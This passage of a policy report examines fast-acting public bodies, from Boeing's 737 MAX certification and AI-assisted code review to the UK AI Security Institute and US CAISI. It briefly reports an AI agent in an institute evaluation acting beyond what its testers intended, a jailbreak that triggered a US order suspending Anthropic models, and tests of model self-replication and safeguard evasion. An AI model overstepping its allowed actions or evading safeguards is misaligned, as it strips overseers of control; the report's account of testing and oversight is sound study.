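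In November 2016, Boeing had surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not prove that pressure caused the errors in MCAS, and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Even if government engineers had done all the work, the crashes might still have happened if Boeing had withheld what its pilot found. But the employees best placed to tell the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Boeing also lost far more time than it saved by avoiding pilot training, because the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

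In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act for the agency, and those employees can speak to the FAA directly. Supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

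In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff in a way that left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. In January 2024, part of a 737 MAX's fuselage had blown off in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The FAA had issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself since 2019, so independence alone had not been enough. The cabin wall hid the place where the bolts were missing, and Boeing had kept no record of removing them. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, in alternate weeks.

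### Do faster software teams break more?

Most evidence that speed and stability need not conflict, despite cases like MCAS and Power Peg, comes from DORA, a research programme on software teams that Google now runs. DORA measures how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release fails and how quickly the team restores service. *DORA 2025 Faster but Are We Any Better* (2025) recalls the finding that made DORA well known, that the best teams could release hundreds of times a day with lower failure rates than their peers.

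The usual explanation is that frequent releases are small. If a service fails after a team releases 200 changes together, any of them could be the cause. Releasing them one at a time usually leaves only one likely cause, which the team can remove without losing the other 199 changes. AI may weaken this advantage. DORA's 2024 report linked greater use of AI to slower and less stable delivery, and its researchers suspected that AI was encouraging larger changes.

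DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in mid-2025 for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. AI use was now associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability (RedMonk, 2025). DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that this was to be expected, because teams under pressure to move faster put stability second. DeBellis and colleagues concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones.

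Like the surveys of ambidextrous organisations, these rely on people's accounts of their own teams, and good management may explain both speed and stability. Even if surveys show that the two often occur together, they can't show what would happen if a struggling team doubled its pace. Most of DORA's respondents also work on software whose failures do not kill anyone.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By comparing developers with their colleagues in the same month, the researchers tied an increase of about 1.5 times to each person's own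 use of AI. They could not tell how much of the rest came from AI.

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which on its own suggests that the firm became faster without becoming less careful. But the median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of changes that any human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Since the firm was handling 3.1 times as many changes, the number that no human reviewed must have risen about ninefold.

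The number of reversals can also grow while their rate stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. Reversals don't include faults that nobody has found yet, and fewer people were now reading the code. The rate is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one change in 200,000 caused a loss like Knight's, there would be a 37% chance that a study of this size included none. The firm had also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories. In the older repositories, the gain from AI was small and uncertain.

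Human review has weakened at other firms too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human colleagues reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines of code in early 2024. Some of the fall may reflect better code or better automatic checks, but the companies building frontier models are among those whose staff now examine new code less closely.

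### Small steps, a way back and checkers with power

Small changes make a fault easier to find, but they do not limit the damage it can do. Knight's fatal mistake was failing to copy one program to one server. Only a cap on orders that applied whatever the cause would have contained the loss. An agency that lets staff or software act without prior approval could similarly cap how many cases they may decide before someone examines a sample.

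Automatic tests are quick and suit faults that someone has already defined. Knight's compliance staff confirmed that existing controls worked but did not notice that a necessary one was missing. Firms still need some human reviewers to look for what the tests leave out, even when software covers 84% of changes. If similar AI systems write and review the code, they may also miss the same faults.

A staged release is worth the extra days only if the early stages run under real conditions and someone compares the results before going further. A regulator could try a new testing requirement on two volunteer developers for a month, but it would learn little if neither released a model during that time.

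Rolling back is safe only if the earlier state was sound and the team has practiced returning to it. Knight's attempt met neither condition. A regulator that withdraws a faulty order may likewise find that companies have already redesigned their products to comply. Firms and regulators can agree in advance which changes may go ahead without a new review, as they already do for some medical software, and these agreements could also specify how to undo the changes.

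Reporting lines matter less than who controls reviewers' pay, deadlines and access to information. JPMorgan's reviewers had a separate chain of command but accepted the investment office's timetable, and Boeing's managers could still influence the salaries of staff who acted for the FAA. A public body that sets up a fast team should therefore let its reviewers decide when their review is finished. Someone other than the team's head should decide the reviewers' promotions, and reviewers should be able to take concerns to the body's auditors without asking the team first.

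## How far does the UK AI Security Institute show that a start-up inside government works?

Reviewers inside a company depend on it for their pay and much of their information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead uses public money to employ its own testers, who examine the frontier models that private companies build. It has had most of the advantages that could help a public body move fast: a prime minister's backing, outside experts, its own budget and permission to bypass the usual recruitment process. With these advantages, it should succeed if any start-up inside government can.

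### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, gave it an initial £100 million and said it was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models that people can adapt to many uses. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce and report directly to him. Hogarth later wrote that the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

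The new taskforce at first had the broad aim of helping Britain build and adopt foundation models safely, but within months it was mainly preparing to test models built by others. Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce, it had no regulator alongside it with the power to act on the results. It became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress crime and national security.

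The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, and over £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not divide the money between these purposes, so the institute's share is unclear.

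The institute's leaders have changed often. Adam Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (2025). By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to Sunak, who now shares the job with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, stepped back as its chief technology officer at the end of that month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new body, separate from the 2023 taskforce, that leads Prime Minister Andy Burnham's wider work on AI. On 30 November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

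The institute's current place in government is unclear. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government broke up in July 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now serves in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Four months after the break-up, the institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described it as part of DSIT.

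Even so, the institute has survived two changes of prime minister, which many protected teams fail to do. When Burnham faced senior MPs in November, he credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding it. The US Digital Service also survived a change of president, but a later president took it over. Still, both main parties want to keep the institute, so a reshuffle threatens it less than it threatened GDS when GDS depended on one minister.

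### Hiring under class approvals

The institute's most original contribution to public administration may be how it hires. At leading AI companies, a candidate often goes from application to first day in about a week, while a civil service competition usually takes months. By law, civil servants must be hired on merit through fair and open competition. The independent Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, can make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them.

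Departments can approve most temporary appointments by exception themselves, for up to two years. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), the Commission must approve each one at Pay Band 2, typically director level, and each one paid at least that band's minimum, whatever the grade. The minimum is about £100,000, and good AI engineers can earn more elsewhere. The institute therefore had to apply separately for each senior engineer, and a company could hire the person while the application was pending.

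In 2024 it took the problem to the Commission, and the two worked out a pilot of what the Commission calls class approvals. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) and its published lists of appointments show how the route works:

1. The department makes a business case. Here it argued that the team had to start quickly and that nobody across government had the necessary skills.
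2. The Commission approves a limited number of appointments before the department knows whom it will appoint. It sets conditions on the type of role and the method of selection, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The institute interviews candidates and makes fixed-term appointments without going back to the Commission each time.
4. It reports the details of each appointee at regular intervals, and the Commission checks that it has kept to the conditions.
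5. The Commission publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of those at Pay Band 2 and above every six months.

The pilot began with a small number of recruits. As the institute's reporting improved, the Commission raised DSIT's allowance and has since offered the same route to other organisations. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy".

The method saves time because the Commission decides before the search for candidates begins. But it omits a check, since the institute need not run a full open competition. Able people outside the AI world may be less likely to hear about a post, and the institute chooses from a narrower field. The conditions partly make up for this loss by requiring criteria set beforehand and prompt publication, both of which the VIP lane for protective equipment lacked.

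The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* covers 33 appointments reported for the middle six months of 2025. Fifteen were 24-month temporary appointments at the institute, the only body on the list to hire people outright. The other 18 were secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government for a time.

Six of the 15 had titles such as research engineer, software engineer or data scientist, which did not suggest that they managed anyone. They appear beside the institute's head of testing and its chief information security officer because the band can refer to salary as well as grade. The civil service normally pays people more for managing larger teams, and the institute also pays more for scarce technical skills. Its advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff total pay of between £65,000 and £145,000. At the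 top of that range, about £69,000 was the ordinary salary for the grade, which a manager without the technical allowance would also have earned, and the rest was the allowance. The difference could cause resentment, but without the allowance the institute would probably have had managers and few people to run the tests.

The Commission designed the pilot and gives a favourable account of it, but does not report how many weeks the institute saved, how many candidates it rejected or how many recruits stayed. The Commission's 2024 review of other exceptions criticised departments that asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. An observer might ask for the same explanation of the 15 identical 24-month terms. The institute could fairly reply that researchers will not leave a well-paid job for a six-month contract.

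Those terms should all run out during 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies and wants an international agreement on AI safety. The Commission can approve extensions, and its rules allow some temporary staff to become permanent. Unless the institute arranges extensions or permanent posts early, it may lose its testers just as ministers offer the testers' services to other countries.

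Because terms are short, people also return to the companies whose models they tested. The published lists omit financial interests, which the Vaccine Taskforce did register. MPs have worried about a related case outside the institute. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, questioned how Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, could chair a public research agency while lobbying for Anthropic.

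### Tests, tools and trends

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer lets the institute use a model before its release. Testers set the model tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, then attack its safeguards to see whether it will give help it should refuse. They send the results to the developer and sometimes publish a version. In December 2024, for example, the institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. It later published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the model was announced, which showed that a public body can keep up with a launch if it already has the staff, tools and access.

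The institute also released Inspect, free software for running such evaluations. A tester defines a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Because these parts are separate, the tester can run the same tasks on next month's model by changing little more than its name, much as the RECOVERY trial could add a drug. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. That is good evidence of its quality, since these bodies were able to build their own tools and did not have to use Britain's.

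The institute's fullest public account of its results is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute reported that models' success on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

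These figures go out of date quickly. The government's December 2025 announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every five months, and the newest models were exceeding that trend. Over a year, the eight-month rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the five-month rate by about 5.3. A minister who had planned cyber defences around the December figure would have needed to revise the plan within six months.

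The institute has also exposed a weakness in its own methods. Evaluations usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task. The institute showed that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. A low cap may therefore make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

### What the findings changed

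Developers have changed their safeguards after the institute's tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had received more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the institute and had made engineering, enforcement or training changes in response to some of them. Anthropic wrote that one of the institute's attacks had led the company to restructure a safeguard instead of patching the one fault. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but their statements are specific enough to count as some evidence. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, DSIT's 2026 annual report counts dozens of vulnerabilities found before release.

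The number of vulnerabilities found measures the testers' activity more than any gain in safety. A developer's own staff might have found the same faults a week later, or attackers might have switched to another method. The 40-fold rise in effort is a better measure because it reflects how much work an attack takes. But the companies were improving their safeguards anyway, and nobody knows how much of the rise came from the institute.

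The institute's effect on releases is harder to see. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's work helps companies take account of risk when deciding on deployment, but it names no decision that changed. There is no well-documented case of a developer cancelling or delaying a release because of the institute's findings. Some changes of plan may have stayed private, and a developer that fixes a fault in time has no need to delay. But the public cannot tell whether companies follow the institute's advice when it is inconvenient.

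The institute's clearest influence on government came in late 2026. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They called this conclusion highly uncertain. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read from the letter in Parliament, published it and announced the Cabinet committee.

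A written warning reached the public within a day, which is very fast for official advice. The letter probably confirmed a decision more than it caused one. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records that Burnham told MPs he had also spoken to the leaders of AI companies, and that he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Still, without the institute, the prime minister would have had to rely much more on what the companies told him.

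### How the institute lost access

The institute has no legal right to see a model. Developers promised early access around the time of the Bletchley summit, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet provided it. Cooperation then improved, and by 2026 early testing had become a normal part of many launches.

Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official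 told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and also that it made the request "because they're American companies".

By 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a second model within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, news also carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies commented at first. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

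The institute was without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days, since it had already lost access by 9 September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the request and the restoration of access, but that is the time between two newspaper reports. Anthropic's launches came a median of 42 days apart in 2026, so a month without access can cover most of the time a model is new.

When a company sells a model to everyone, the institute can buy access after release, though probably without the inside knowledge and relaxed safeguards that a partner gets. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had made the model available only to selected US organisations. The institute can also test open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. It found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By testing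 them, officials could have learned roughly how capable frontier models were in the spring.

Diplomacy ended the dispute quickly, but the institute could not demand reasons or appeal to a court, as a company that loses a licence can, because it had lost something granted as a favour. The two governments did not publish any terms they may have agreed for the future, and the White House could make the same request next month.

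### Should the law guarantee access?

MPs have used the episode to argue for legal powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, praised the institute but identified ten gaps around it. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if public testers and the company disagree about a risk. The committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. Other gaps concern the power to stop a release, independent checks on companies' safety claims and protection for whistleblowers.

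Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) had called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was concerned mainly with harms such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and the lack of a remedy. Its 20 recommendations would place duties on both developers and the organisations that use AI, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

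A legal right to access models would make the institute harder to exclude and give companies a reason to refuse an informal request from another government. It would also treat developers equally, since a cooperative company now accepts scrutiny that a competitor can avoid. The institute could also publish an unfavourable result without worrying about losing access to the next model.

The argument for leaving the institute as a trusted tester is that companies will be more open with it. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, which a legal demand for a model might not produce. If it could also punish companies, their lawyers would probably decide what to hand over. The Boeing 737 MAX case gives this argument some support, because the US aviation regulator had extensive legal powers and still did not learn what a test pilot had found. But the regulator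 might have learned even less without those powers, and it went wrong partly because it trusted Boeing too much.

A more serious obstacle is that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, which the committee on business and trade accepts are outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make access to models a condition of selling them in Britain. But if the US government turned its request into an order, an American company could not obey both governments, and Britain could enforce its law only by denying the product to its own users. A right of access would help even less with a Chinese developer that has no British business and publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A statute would therefore have strengthened the institute's position in September, but would not have guaranteed the result.

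Parliament could also give the institute a legal right of access without making it a regulator. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence, but it only investigates and recommends. It does not assign blame, and other bodies decide whether to change the rules or punish anyone. Under a similar law, a developer would have to give the institute a model and the relevant test records, while a minister or separate regulator decided whether to restrict the model. Developers could still lose by being candid, since the findings could lead to restrictions. But the institute could keep its technical focus, and a company could challenge a restriction before a body that had not run the tests.

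The government has not committed to any of this. The human rights committee's report gave ministers until mid-November to answer, and they stated their view most clearly elsewhere. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was considering "the full range of potential interventions". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using a cyber security bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Such a change might require essential services to report more, but it would not by itself give the institute a right to test models.

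On 30 November Burnham proposed four international principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. His office's announcement called for urgent international agreement on these and promised no legislation except the cyber security bill. An international agreement makes sense because the leading developers are foreign. But without a law on access, the institute may spend all of Britain's G20 year promoting independent checks while needing the developers' permission to carry them out. The government asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, which they can refuse.

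### Who judges the testers?

The institute answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. No dedicated statute sets out its directors' duties, so MPs have to judge it against aims that ministers can change. DSIT's annual report and accounts went to the House of Commons in July 2026, before the move to new departments had settled. The institute gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October, after former employees of AI companies and then current representatives of the developers, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Civil Service Commission checks the institute's use of class approvals. Parliament and the Commission can ask for explanations, and ministers can change the institute's leaders or budget.

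The institute publishes a good deal for a body that handles secrets, including research, some model evaluations, its research agenda, details of grants and joint statements with other governments. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* aggregates results, which protects commercially sensitive information and keeps attackers from learning which safeguard is weakest, but also prevents customers from comparing developers. The institute could publish more about faults that companies have already fixed, including how long each repair took.

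In the summer of 2026 the institute had to explain a failure in one of its own evaluations. An AI agent, which had internet access by design, acted beyond what the testers intended. Narayan (2026) reported this to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*, alongside incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute detected the incident, stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its test systems.

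That response was creditable, and faster than many agencies would manage. But Narayan said that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the incidents. The institute judges other organisations' controls, yet it had not applied the best available controls to itself, and it carried out the published investigation itself. Its independence from the companies had not protected it from the ordinary mistakes of a team working quickly on something new.

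No outsider appears to have evaluated whether the institute makes AI safer. Parliamentary committees have praised its expertise, and journalists have begun to ask whether it still suits its purpose, as in Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), but neither group has measured its effect. An auditor with access to confidential files could take every vulnerability the institute reported in one year and record whether the developer already knew of it, how soon the developer fixed it and whether a similar attack still worked six months later. The auditor could also ask which release decisions changed. Such a review would cost little compared with the institute's £66 million a year, and testers could continue examining new models in the meantime.

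## What did the United States gain and lose by acting fast on frontier models in 2026?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot stop a company from selling it. In the United States, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 about its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company responded within hours by switching them off for every customer. The department employs testers much like the British ones, but they seem to have had little influence on the government's decision.

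### The testers in the Commerce Department

The US testing unit began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Joe Biden's administration set up after a 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. The unit was still called CAISI during the summer's disputes.

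CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for making the tests public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI expanded the scheme, which its director said would help it "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed a web page describing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

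CAISI is small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raises its annual budget to about $15 million. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. It also notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. That may understate CAISI's work, since it can pass findings to other agencies privately, but the difference is about what one would expect from their budgets.

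CAISI also lost two directors within three months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has since been acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

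### Why CAISI stopped publishing, and what it publishes now

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction reflected a growing worry that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within government.

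The worry is reasonable, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into computers would also help attackers. But members of both parties objected to the pause. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in a letter that CAISI's public work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and he asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democrat Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the pause, in a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

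Publication has partly resumed. In July CAISI and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST has also posted an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda, which the administration's own AI plan told it to study. In November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. That description seems too broad, but the published assessments cover Chinese models, and buyers of American models would want the same assessments.

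On 24 November the unit published draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public has 90 days to comment, until 22 February, which is about twice the median gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026. Slow consultation does little harm here, because the guidance covers methods and will outlast any one model.

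The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the unit. In April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some critics feared the government might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money.

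Both effects are possible. CAISI's isolation was a weakness in June, when it was left out of decisions about Anthropic. But a tester who reports to the decision-makers has the same problem as the Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft. Publishing test results would let outsiders notice if the White House had changed or ignored them, so the move makes the pause on publication more harmful.

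### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind that pause on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cyber security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency 60 days to design a scheme for testing frontier models. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks. NIST had only a consulting role. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

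The scheme works in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials and using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
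4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Each step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or advance clearance for new models. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, but here it means a developer could not go to court if the government kept a model for 50 days.

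Officials and companies had argued over the length of the window. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ninety days would have been longer than either gap between Anthropic's three Fable launches. Thirty days suits an agency whose tests already exist, and a developer can use the time to finish its own tests. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may still be too short to find some risks, that developers can decline to take part, and that the government's store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. The order also provided no new money.

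The agencies finished the framework almost on time. The deadline was Saturday 1 August, and a White House official confirmed on Monday that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Agencies usually take years to write a rule, so 62 days was very quick.

But the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question mattered a good deal because British testers had just lost access to new American models for several weeks. In September, after a lawsuit, the administration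 had reached a deal with the campaign group Protect Democracy Project over records about the framework. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Mythos in the spring to selected organisations only, because it could find and exploit flaws in software. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards meant to block those abilities. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, it received the Commerce Department's letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

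Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it could obey the department's order only by cutting off everyone, even though the department had not ordered a general shutdown. Both models were off by midnight, but older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The trigger was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated it. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only when the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets this account beside Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that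 were already known.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK institute and others had tested the model for weeks before launch and found no general way around the safeguards.

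Neither account settles how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had a product to defend, and Sacks had publicly attacked the company before. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so if it was the source, it had little reason to exaggerate. The jailbreak therefore probably existed, but that doesn't show how serious it was. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is useful but covers only the flaws in one demonstration. The same request might turn up something much worse in another company's code.

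CAISI was well placed to find out. It seems to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on what happened. The people who mattered were Sacks, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had become unavailable.

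Negotiation seems to have ended the shutdown. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Fable 5 was probably back on sale by 24 July, when Anthropic launched Opus 5 and compared it with Fable 5 on price and performance. If so, the shutdown lasted six weeks at most.

### Is using a model an export?

The department used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the goods and information that American companies may send abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

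Commerce has often sent these private letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Rozenshtein believes this was the first time it used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

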